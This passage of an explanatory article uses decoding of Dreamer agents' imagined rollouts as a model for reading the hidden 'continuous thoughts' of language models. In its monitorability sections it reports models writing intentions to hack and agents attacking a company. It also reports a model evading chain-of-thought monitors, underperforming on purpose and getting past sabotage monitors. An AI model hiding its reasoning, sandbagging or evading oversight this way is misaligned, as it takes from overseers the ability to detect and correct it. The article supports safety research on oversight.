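# Decoding imagined rollouts in Dreamer agents as a model for reading the latent thoughts of language models

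## Why anyone would want to decode a model's latent states

Latent-state decoding means turning the internal numbers of a neural network into something a person can look at or read, such as a picture or a sentence. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. As it runs, it turns its input into long lists of internal numbers that hold whatever it has computed so far. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so a person can learn very little by reading them directly.

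Dreamer, a family of agents that learn to play games and control simulated robots, learns from predicted futures that consist entirely of lists of numbers. A second network can decode these lists into images that look like frames of video. The need for decoding is newer in language models. Most of the advanced ones reason in written words before they answer, and researchers can read those words. Some experimental ones instead feed lists of numbers back to themselves, and researchers would like a way to read these too.

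### Vectors, encoders and decoders

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A heating engineer might describe a room by the vector (17, 0, 1), meaning that the temperature is 17 degrees, the boiler is off and the window is open. This vector representation of the room is readable because the engineer chose what each entry stands for. The vectors inside a neural network often have hundreds or thousands of entries, and training doesn't specify what each one means. An entry may be related to many features of the input, each of which may depend on many entries.

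An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector. Take a grey photograph of a clock face, 64 pixels by 64, which amounts to 4,096 numbers. An encoder might reduce it to two. A decoder runs the other way: it takes the two numbers and draws a clock face. An autoencoder is the pair joined together, with training that pushes the drawing to match the photograph. The training needs a measure of the mismatch, the reconstruction loss, and a common choice averages the squared differences between pixels:

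loss = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original, x̂ᵢ is its brightness in the rebuilt version, and n is the number of pixels. A pixel with brightness 0.8 in the original and 0.7 in the rebuilt version adds 0.01 to the sum.

Suppose the encoder turns a picture of a clock at ten past four into (0.31, −1.7). The decoder can draw the hands in the right place from those two numbers, but a person cannot tell the time from them, because training did not require one number to stand for the hour and the other for the minutes. Decoders are appealing because a vector can contain information that a person cannot see in it. Researchers can also fit a decoder to the vectors of a trained network without changing the network. This is called a post-hoc decoder.

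### Policies and world models

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. A simple thermostat's policy is to switch the boiler on below 19 degrees. A world model is a learned network that predicts what an agent will observe, and what reward it will get, if it takes given actions. In a heated house, it might predict that ten minutes of heating will warm the hall from 17 degrees to 18, and that without heating the hall will cool to 16.5. An agent with both can test its policy on the world model's predictions before using it to control the boiler.

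Dreamer's world model summarises the situation at each time step in a vector, the latent state. It predicts the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state and an action. The policy then picks another action, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence of latent states, actions and rewards is an imagined rollout. The world model produces it without new observations from the environment, and it contains no images. To see what it represents, researchers apply a reconstruction decoder, a network trained to rebuild an observation from a latent state, to each step. The decoded images form a short video of the predicted future, which may not happen.

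### Reasoning in words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. If the answer is wrong, a reader can often find the mistake in the written steps, but can't check the vectors inside the layers by reading them in the same way.

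*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, explains why the written steps also matter to the model's own computation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves only upward through the layers. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only through a written token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before therefore has to go through the text at some point.

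Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can by default understand what it writes. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture. The second is an observation about current models, which learned from human text and tend to use words in their ordinary senses, but a model could in principle use the same tokens as a private code.

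A continuous thought is a hidden vector that a language model feeds back as its next input in place of a written token, so a late layer can pass its results on without any text.

### Why safety researchers read it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well observers can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that has the same intention but doesn't write it down.

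A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate. Korbak and colleagues list statements that models have written while misbehaving, including "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The reasoning can contain intentions that training would have penalised in the final answer, because reinforcement learning on reasoning models mostly rewards the answer and does not grade the steps that led to it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

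Written reasoning has also helped investigators after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

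How far anyone can rely on a model's written reasoning depends on why the model wrote it down. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where the model cannot do the task without writing, from propensity, where it could but tends to write anyway. Necessity gives the stronger assurance, though even then the model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. If the model writes only out of propensity, a harmless transcript is weak evidence that the rest of its reasoning was harmless too.

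Experiments support this caution. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic researchers put hints into exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may overstate the problem, since Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. The same report describes a British simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked the records of an older OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the older model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a plausible account of an action can evidently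 mislead a monitor as well as inform it. Any decoder that produces fluent explanations of hidden vectors carries the same risk.

### What is changing

In March 2026 the outlook for written reasoning still seemed fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their reasoning text on request, which makes it harder for them to hide things in it.

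Six months later the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI added that most of this evidence came from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

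Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one of its tests, also reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models had to solve mathematics problems with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Each such gain reduces the number of tasks on which a model has to write out its reasoning.

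Architecture may further reduce how much of a model's reasoning appears in its text. Kahn reports that part of Astra's network is a looped transformer, which passes its output through the same block of layers several times before any of it becomes text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found that some architectural changes, as well as better pretraining, improve unwritten reasoning. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

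Astra still writes chains of thought, and OpenAI still monitors them, so it does not reason only in continuous thoughts. But Korbak and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that models reasoning in a continuous space might not need to put any of their thoughts into words, and several experts Kahn quotes feared that Astra would make such designs normal.

### The proposal

If language models come to reason in vectors instead of text, a monitor might still be able to follow their reasoning with the help of a decoder. Dreamer's latent states are unreadable as raw vectors, but a decoder can turn them into images. A decoder for continuous thoughts might turn them into words, which a chain-of-thought monitor could then read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) comes close to this idea when it suggests training another model to translate reasoning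 artifacts into text that a monitor can check.

Such a translator is hard to train because a continuous thought comes with no English original, whereas Dreamer's decoder has a target for every training example, the image that the agent received at that moment. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay whose title uses a common nickname for such hidden reasoning, describes one way around this from earlier research on communicating agents. Two agents saw the same pair of bird pictures, but only the first knew which picture had a star, and it sent the second a message in vectors. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the starred picture from the message alone, in effect translating the message into the situation that had prompted it.

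That is a sensible target when the agents cooperate. Whether it would satisfy a safety monitor depends on what one asks of a translation.

### Decodable, faithful, complete

A hypothetical heating controller keeps three numbers in memory: the hall temperature, the time of day and the boiler's water pressure. At six every morning it turns on the boiler, however warm the hall is, unless the pressure has dropped below one bar. This morning's line in its printed log reads "Hall 16 °C. Boiler on."

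The log is accurate, but it will probably mislead a householder into thinking that the cold switched the boiler on. The temperature is decodable from the controller's memory, which means that some decoder can recover it, whether or not the controller uses it. To check whether it does, an engineer overwrites the stored 16 with 25, leaves the other two numbers alone and waits for six o'clock. The log now reads 25 and the boiler fires as usual. This test is a causal intervention, which in a neural network means changing a vector inside the running model to see whether the behaviour changes. A faithful decoding reports content that is present in the vector and affects what the model does next. The log is not faithful, because the temperature does not affect whether the boiler fires.

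If the log instead prints the time, "06:00. Boiler on.", it is faithful, because the boiler stays off when the engineer sets the stored time back to five. It is still not complete, because a complete decoding includes everything in the vector that the behaviour depends on. This log omits the pressure, so the householder will learn that pressure matters when it drops and the house stays cold.

Measures designed for written reasoning do not settle these questions by themselves. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) prompts any capable language model to score legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (how much of the needed reasoning it contains). Coverage is similar to completeness. But both scores come from reading the text, and the first log reads well, so its flaw showed only after a change to the controller's memory.

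*Reflections on Neuralese* gives an example where the last distinction matters most. Suppose one hidden thought means "I'm going to faithfully implement this code" and another means "I'm going to deceive the user while implementing this code". A translator that recovers the situation that prompted the thought, as in the bird experiment, would translate both as "Please write me secure code". Both vectors may well contain that request, and it may well influence what the model does, since the model goes on to write code. The translation could therefore be faithful in both cases and still omit the deception.

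## How Dreamer's decoder turns an imagined rollout into images

Dreamer's decoder is one of six networks in the agent's world model. All six are trained together, and the decoder's images depend on what the other five pass to it. DreamerV3, the third version of the agent, is the easiest to explain. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it with one set of settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human players. The peer-reviewed version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), gives the same equations.

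### The six networks

At each time step t, the agent receives an observation xₜ. In Minecraft this includes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The latent state has two parts, hₜ and zₜ.

The first part, hₜ, works as a memory. The sequence model, a recurrent network (one that takes its own earlier output as input), computes it from the previous latent state and the previous action aₜ₋₁:

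hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The current observation does not appear in this equation. It enters through the encoder, which produces the second part of the latent state:

zₜ ∼ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The sign ∼ means that the network outputs probabilities and the program draws zₜ from them at random. Each draw selects one option for each of several variables. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced this format in DreamerV2, with 32 variables of 32 options each. Written as zeros and ones, zₜ then has 1,024 entries, of which 32 are ones.

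The dynamics predictor fills in the same test without the image:

ẑₜ ∼ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

hₜ and zₜ together form the posterior state, which the world model computes with sight of the current observation. hₜ and ẑₜ form the prior state, which it predicts without it. Suppose the agent turns a corner in a maze for the first time and there is a red door. The encoder receives an image of the door and can record it in zₜ. The dynamics predictor has only the memory of the corridor and the turn to work from, so the best it can do is give sensible probabilities to a door, a wall or another corridor.

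The other three networks take the whole latent state as input:

- Reward predictor: r̂ₜ ∼ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continuation predictor: ĉₜ ∼ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ), where 1 means that the episode goes on and 0 that it ends
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ∼ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The image decoder is roughly the encoder in reverse. The encoder shrinks the picture in stages to a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 positions, and the decoder expands a small grid in stages into a full picture. Minecraft observations also include numbers, such as the player's health and counts of more than 400 items. A separate small network reconstructs those, so a video of a rollout shows only part of what the world model reconstructs.

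This combination of a memory and a random part, called a recurrent state-space model, comes from PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) tested each part on its own in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. A state without randomness can represent only one future, and a state that is random throughout tends to lose information from one step to the next. PlaNet did worse without the memory, and without the random part it did not learn at all. Information about the current image can reach the decoder only through the random draw, so the decoder cannot copy pixels without going through the latent state.

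### The three losses

To train the world model, the program takes recorded sequences from the agent's past experience, runs the six networks over them and adjusts all six together. The adjustment follows the gradient, which gives, for every adjustable number in the networks, the direction and rate at which changing it would alter the loss. The loss at each time step is a weighted sum of three terms:

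L = 1 × L_pred + 1 × L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss covers the three networks that take the whole latent state:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(rₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(cₜ | zₜ, hₜ)

Each term is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which for images is the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels, up to a constant.

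The other two losses compare the encoder's probabilities with the dynamics predictor's:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they agree. It is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the encoder is certain of one option, the divergence is 1 nat when the predictor gave that option a 37% chance and 3 nats when it gave it 5%. Both networks mix a 1% share of equal probabilities into their output so that no option gets a probability of zero, because a zero from the predictor could make the divergence infinite.

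The two formulas contain the same divergence and differ in the position of sg ("stop gradient"), which marks whatever is inside its brackets as fixed during training. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, and the representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder's output towards the prediction. Some of this second pull is useful, because latent states that are easier to predict make better rollouts, but too much would remove details that the agent needs. Hafner and colleagues note that complex 3D scenes need a stronger pull, while games in which single pixels matter need a weaker one.

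The 1 in each formula is a floor. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat, the loss stays at 1 and has no gradient, so training concentrates on the prediction loss. Without such a floor, the networks could settle on a useless solution in which zₜ is the same whatever the image contains. Such a zₜ would be perfectly predictable, but it would carry no information about the observation. (The losses also have a reading in information theory, which matters for what a low value guarantees.)

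During training the decoder receives only posterior states, because each reconstruction needs a real image as its target. In an imagined rollout it receives prior states, which it was never trained on. It can still produce sensible images from them because the dynamics loss has made the two kinds of state similar. A decoded rollout therefore relies on both a decoder that can depict what a latent state contains and a predictor whose states resemble those the encoder would have produced.

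### Decoding one rollout

Hafner and colleagues show decoded rollouts from a maze and from a simulated four-legged robot. Each rollout starts from a video that was not in the training data, with a record of the action taken at every step. The world model receives the first five images and all the actions, then predicts the next 45 images without any further images as input.

For the first five steps, the encoder takes each image together with the memory and produces z₁ to z₅, so the latent state (h₅, z₅) summarises the five images. From the sixth step on, the model receives no images. The sequence model computes h₆ from h₅, z₅ and the recorded action a₅. The dynamics predictor draws ẑ₆ from h₆, and the decoder turns h₆ and ẑ₆ into the sixth frame. For the seventh frame, the sequence model takes h₆, ẑ₆ and the action a₆, and the same steps repeat until frame 50. The decoded frames never go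 back into the model, so even if the decoder drew every frame in the wrong colours, the later latent states would be the same.

The video in the maze example looks like footage from a walk through the maze, and the one in the robot example shows the robot's movements continuing. The actions come from real recordings, so viewers can compare each video with the real frames 6 to 50. A second run from the same five images and actions could produce a different video, because the dynamics predictor makes a new random draw at each step. In a part of the maze that the five images did not show, several continuations may be equally reasonable, and the video shows one of them.

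The paper also gives examples from Minecraft, where the agent takes 20 steps a second and 45 frames cover a little over two seconds of play. From the maze and robot videos, the paper concludes that the world model has learned the underlying structure of each environment. A few short clips are weak evidence for that. Better, though indirect, evidence is that policies that learn from the world model's predictions score well in the real environments, which would be hard to explain if the predictions were badly wrong.

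### Imagination runs without the decoder

Decoding an imagined rollout into images does not change the rollout. *Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019), which introduced Dreamer, calls the decoder the observation model and states that it "is only used to provide a learning signal".

Leaving the images out saves a lot of computation. DreamerV2 can run 2,500 imagined rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor. While learning one Atari game, it trains its policy on 468 billion imagined latent states, about 10,000 times the number of real observations it receives. Decoded and played at 20 frames a second, the imagined states would make a video more than 700 years long. Anyone who watches decoded rollouts sees only a tiny sample, so it matters how the researcher picked it.

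Two further networks learn from these rollouts. The actor is Dreamer's policy: it takes a latent state and outputs probabilities for each action. The critic takes a latent state and estimates the total reward that will follow from it. Neither receives an image. In DreamerV3, each training rollout starts from the latent state of a remembered situation and runs for 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The program then works backwards through the rollout and computes a return for each step:

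Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, cₜ is the continuation prediction and vₜ is the critic's estimate. The factor γ = 0.997 makes later rewards count slightly less. The factor λ = 0.95 sets how much the return relies on the rest of the rollout rather than the critic's estimate. At the last step, the return is just the critic's estimate, which stands in for everything beyond the fifteenth step. The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns to favour actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate.

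In Minecraft, a 15-step imagined rollout covers three quarters of a second, while an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic's estimate of future reward therefore has to account for nearly all of what makes an action worthwhile, and the image decoder cannot display that estimate.

### Acting without looking ahead

DreamerV3 trains its actor on imagined rollouts, but it does not run any when it plays the real game. Instead, the encoder processes the current observation, the world model updates the latent state, and the program draws an action from the actor's probabilities. Hafner and colleagues describe this as acting "without lookahead planning".

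A decoded rollout is therefore a sample of the material the policy learned from. It doesn't show the agent deliberating, because the agent doesn't weigh its options before it moves. The published 45-frame videos test the world model and don't show what the policy practised on, because their actions come from recordings instead of the actor and they run three times as long as a training rollout. To see what the policy practised on, a researcher would have to start from a remembered situation, let the actor choose the actions and decode the 15 steps that follow.

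Such a video could still help explain a policy's habits. If the imagined robot regularly passed through a table leg without slowing down, that might explain why the real one keeps walking into it. But the video would not show why the robot took a particular step. The actor may have learned something like foresight in training, but any such computation happens inside the network in a single pass and does not appear in a rollout.

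PlaNet has the same kind of world model as Dreamer but no actor, and it searches for each action by running rollouts at the moment of decision. It draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions and predicts the rewards of each. It then keeps the best 100 and draws another 1,000 sequences that resemble them. After ten rounds, it performs the average of the first actions in the best sequences. When the next observation arrives, it discards the plan and starts again. Each decision therefore involves 10,000 rollouts and 120,000 predicted latent states.

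Decoding PlaNet's rollouts would show futures that the program compared to choose its action. In this respect the images would be much closer to a record of deliberation than anything Dreamer produces, but they would leave out the scores used to choose between the futures. PlaNet ranks the sequences by predicted reward, which it computes directly from the latent states, and Hafner and colleagues note that it does not use the decoder for planning. There may also be no single video that corresponds to the plan, because the chosen action is an average over 100 sequences.

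The first Dreamer outperformed PlaNet without planning at decision time, as PlaNet did. Hafner and colleagues report average scores of 823 for Dreamer and 332 for PlaNet on 20 simulated control tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of planning, because Dreamer also had a critic that estimated rewards beyond the end of the rollout, and PlaNet did not.

### What the images contribute to learning

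The decoder takes no part in imagination or acting, but it has a large effect on training. The gradient of the reconstruction loss passes back through the decoder and the latent states to the encoder and the sequence model, training them to produce latent states from which the decoder can reconstruct the image. The reward predictor's gradient also trains them to retain information that helps predict rewards.

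Hafner and colleagues measured the two effects in DreamerV2 with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see how much depends on it. They blocked one gradient at a time just before it entered the latent states. With the image gradient blocked, the decoder still learned to produce images as well as the states allowed, but its errors no longer changed those states. They trained each variant on 55 Atari games. The main score divides the agent's result in each game by the human world record, caps the ratio at 1 and averages over all the games. The median score is scaled so that a professional player's result equals 1.

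| Variant of DreamerV2 | Average against world record (capped) | Median against professional player | Games worse / better / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 0.25 | 1.64 | – |
| Reward gradient blocked | 0.24 | 1.68 | 22 / 15 / 18 |
| Image gradient blocked | 0.01 | 0.04 | 51 / 3 / 1 |

Blocking the image gradient left an agent that could hardly play, while blocking the reward gradient made little difference on either measure. On a third measure, the plain average of scores relative to a professional player's, the result fell from 11.33 to 6.18 without the reward gradient, though a few games with very high scores dominate that average. The authors suggest that latent states not tied to past rewards may transfer better to new situations, which would explain the 15 games that improved.

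Hafner and colleagues ran a similar test on DreamerV3 across 14 tasks and report the results as learning curves. Performance again depended mostly on the reconstruction loss. This time they blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction together, and found that these gradients do improve performance on some of the tasks.

Other training signals can replace image reconstruction. For example, Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, which learns a world model without reconstructing pixels. The ablation removed the image gradient without substituting another signal, so it doesn't show that images are necessary. It does show why decoding works so well in the standard Dreamer. Training with this decoder largely shaped the agent's latent states, so the decoder can turn them into images. A post-hoc decoder lacks this advantage because the vectors it translates were formed without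 it.

### From the first Dreamer to Dreamer 4

The first Dreamer, in 2019, handled only tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. DreamerV2 replaced the continuous random part of the latent state with the multiple-choice format and reached human-level scores on Atari. DreamerV3 added the techniques, including the 1-nat floor, that let the same settings work on almost every task. All three train the decoder together with the rest of the world model and give the decoder and the actor the same latent state as input.

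Dreamer 4 changes both of these things. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first train an encoder and a decoder by themselves, as an autoencoder that turns each frame of video into a set of continuous vectors. The loss has two terms:

L = L_MSE + 0.2 × L_LPIPS

The autoencoder is trained to reduce two measures of the difference between the original image and its reconstruction. The first is the squared difference between pixels. The second is the difference between the features a vision network extracts from the two images, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences. During training, a random share of each image, up to 90%, is hidden from the encoder, so the encoder and decoder have to fill in what is missing. The autoencoder's weights are then fixed, and a separate, larger transformer learns to predict the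 next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions. It starts from random noise and refines it into a prediction in four passes.

The new world model is far more detailed than the old ones. It learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and people can play inside it with a mouse and keyboard while the decoder draws each predicted frame in real time. Hafner and colleagues gave players 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. Players could complete 14 of them in the new model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of the game. Live play is a harder test of a world model than a fixed clip, because the player chooses actions that no recording contains. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey with later additions, notes that the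 new world model also takes longer to produce each rollout.

The policy still learns in imagination, and it found diamonds in 0.7% of test episodes without ever practising in the real game. Hafner and colleagues also decoded some of its imagined sequences into videos. Unlike the maze and robot clips, these videos show sequences the policy trained on, in which the agent breaks blocks, uses tools and opens crafting tables.

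Dreamer 4's decoded images are further from the policy's input than DreamerV3's. In DreamerV3, the decoder and the actor receive the same vector. In Dreamer 4, the decoder receives the predicted frame vectors, while the policy uses additional vectors inside the transformer, called agent tokens. These combine information from the frames and past actions with a description of the current task. Information flows into the agent tokens but not back to the frame predictions, so the task can influence a predicted frame only through the actions that the policy chooses. Hafner and colleagues designed it this way to stop the world model from predicting success merely because the agent is attempting a task. As a result, if the agent is looking for iron, that goal is present in the vectors that guide its actions, which the decoder never receives.

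## What the images of a rollout leave out

If a decoded frame shows no ball, the latent state may not contain one, and then the agent can't act on it. But the latent state may contain a ball that the decoder failed to draw, in which case the agent can still catch it and the frame misleads only the viewer. The frame looks the same in both cases, so the viewer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as how often the agent catches the ball.

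### Small objects

The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so an object that covers only a few pixels contributes little to it, even if the task depends on that object. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, give the example of a self-driving car whose world model is trained to reconstruct the leaves on nearby trees as faithfully as the traffic lights. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, warn that textures and noise can crowd out smaller things that matter to the task.

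Okada and Taniguchi (2022), in *DreamingV2*, call this failure object vanishing and mark examples of it in images that DreamerV2 reconstructed. Their own agent, DreamingV2, keeps DreamerV2's latent states but drops reconstruction. Instead, its world model learns to pick the image that belongs to a given latent state from a batch of images. DreamingV2 scored 327 to DreamerV2's 165 on a task in which a simulated robot arm lifts an object, and 383 to 190 on one in which the arm opens a door, though the door scores varied a lot between runs. DreamerV2 did better at making a simulated cheetah run (811 to 768) and a figure walk (951 to 857), tasks in which the robot's own body is the main thing to see. This pattern fits object vanishing, but DreamingV2 also trains on randomly shifted images, which may account for part of the difference.

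*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) provides a clearer case. It compares DreamerV3 with MuDreamer, a variant that learns without reconstruction. In the task Cup Catch, a simulated cup has to catch a small ball. DreamerV3 scores 957 out of 1,000 with a plain background, but only 28 when the background is replaced with videos of driving cars, slightly below the 32 that random actions achieve. MuDreamer still scores 905 with the videos. An agent whose latent states contained the ball should do better than chance, so the ball had probably vanished from DreamerV3's states as well as from its decoded images.

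Decoded images from three other tasks with video backgrounds show the same problem on a larger scale. DreamerV3's images reproduced details of the background but lost the robot's body, while MuDreamer's showed the body correctly against a blurred or single-coloured background. A viewer who judged the two world models by the realism of their images would therefore have chosen DreamerV3's, even though it had failed to track the robot's body.

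### Several possible futures

Suppose a ball is about to roll left or right, and the latent state doesn't settle which. A pixel on the left will have brightness 1 if the ball goes left, which happens with probability p, and 0 if it goes right. If the decoder predicts brightness x for that pixel, the expected squared error is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

This is smallest at x = p, so with even chances the decoder does best by drawing a half-bright ball on each side. More generally, the expected squared error is lowest when the decoder draws the average of all the images that might follow, and the average of several sharp images is blurry.

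Dreamer avoids much of this because it picks one option at random before decoding. Okada and Taniguchi explain that DreamerV2's multiple-choice format can represent several separate outcomes, which the bell-shaped distributions of earlier world models handle poorly. The decoded frame can then show a sharp ball on the left, with no sign that the ball could have gone right. The frame looks the same whether the model gave the left side a 90% chance or a 10% chance. To estimate that chance, a viewer has to repeat the rollout many times from the same starting state and count the outcomes.

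### Things the agent remembers

An agent in a maze walks past a red door, then turns to face a blank wall. Its latent state should still contain information about the door, because the world model will need it to predict the view if the agent turns back. Freed and colleagues trace this to an assumption in Dreamer's training that once the current latent state is known, earlier observations add nothing to the prediction of the current image. Anything from the past that helps predict pixels therefore has to pass through the latent state, whether or not it helps with the task. They call this a "remember everything" incentive.

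The decoder is trained to reproduce only the current frame. If the agent has turned from a door to face a blank wall, the decoder draws just the wall, even when the door is still in the latent state and may well affect where the agent goes next. A researcher could look for the door by decoding a second rollout, in which the world model receives actions that turn the agent around. If the door regularly reappears, the latent state contained it. This method works only for facts that some sequence of actions would bring into view. It would not reveal the agent's count of the doors it has passed, for example, if no screen displays that count.

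The incentive to remember also has limits in practice, since a world model that reconstructs the current frame well may still forget things that a longer task requires. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which has no decoder and learns by predicting the encoder's output for the next image. It improved results on tasks that require long memory and navigation through 3D rooms, and matched strong agents on ordinary control tasks. Based on ablations, the paper attributes the gains to prediction across time.

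### Rewards and values

Decoded images don't show predicted rewards or values, so two corridors in the maze may look identical while the critic gives one a much higher value because it leads to the exit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, points out that a model can reproduce images accurately and still work poorly for control if it misses what determines the reward.

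Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, describe a failure that a decoded plan would have hidden. Their controller receives a picture of a goal, such as a T-shaped block in a certain position, and plans 25 actions in five groups of five. A frozen world model predicts the latent state after each group. In place of a reward, the controller uses the distance between that prediction and the goal's latent state:

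dⱼ = (1/D) ‖ẑⱼ − z_G‖²

ẑⱼ is the predicted latent state after group j, z_G is the latent state of the goal picture, and D is the number of entries in each, here 192.

At first, training measured only d₅, the distance at the end of the plan. The controller carried out the first group of actions, observed the result and made a new plan with a new deadline five groups away. It reached the goal in 52% of 50 trials. When it carried out all five groups before replanning, it succeeded 88% of the time, even though frequent replanning should help. Bansal and colleagues found that the controller that replanned after every group kept approaching the goal but delaying its arrival.

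Decoded images of any one of these plans should have shown the block reaching its target, because each plan predicted arrival at the fifth step. Bansal and colleagues found the fault in the predicted distances, which reached their minimum at the fifth group of actions even when the goal was only one group away. One plan that delayed arrival had distances of 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023 and 0.014, while one that arrived promptly had 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015 and 0.014. The training objective gave both the same score because it used only the last distance. They changed it to measure the distance at the step where the goal occurred in the original recording, and success with frequent replanning rose to 94%.

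### Errors that a policy exploits

A world model learns from recorded actions, and its predictions can be badly wrong for actions unlike any in the recordings. Some of those errors will make an action look better than it is. Suppose the recordings don't include a robot pushing a block at full speed, and the world model wrongly predicts that the block will stop on its target. Training on imagined rollouts then rewards the policy for that push as much as for one that would really work. The decoded video shows the block moving quickly to its target and staying there. Nothing in the video distinguishes this from a good plan, because the decoder renders the predicted states whether or not they could occur.

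As a safeguard, Bansal and colleagues fitted a separate probability model to the recorded actions and penalised any planned group of actions that was less probable than 95% of the real ones. When they removed the penalty, the share of planned groups below this threshold rose from 18.7% to 65.2%. The success rate hardly changed, at 50% without the penalty and 52% with it, so the unfamiliar actions did no noticeable harm on this task. The experiment shows how readily planning drifts away from the data, but it doesn't show a policy benefiting from a particular error.

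How long a policy trains in imagination may also matter. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) found that training a policy for longer in a fixed world model of Craftax, a simplified version of Minecraft, could improve its first results in the game but make it worse at adapting afterwards, possibly because the policy had come to depend on peculiarities of the model.

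### Agents trained without reconstruction

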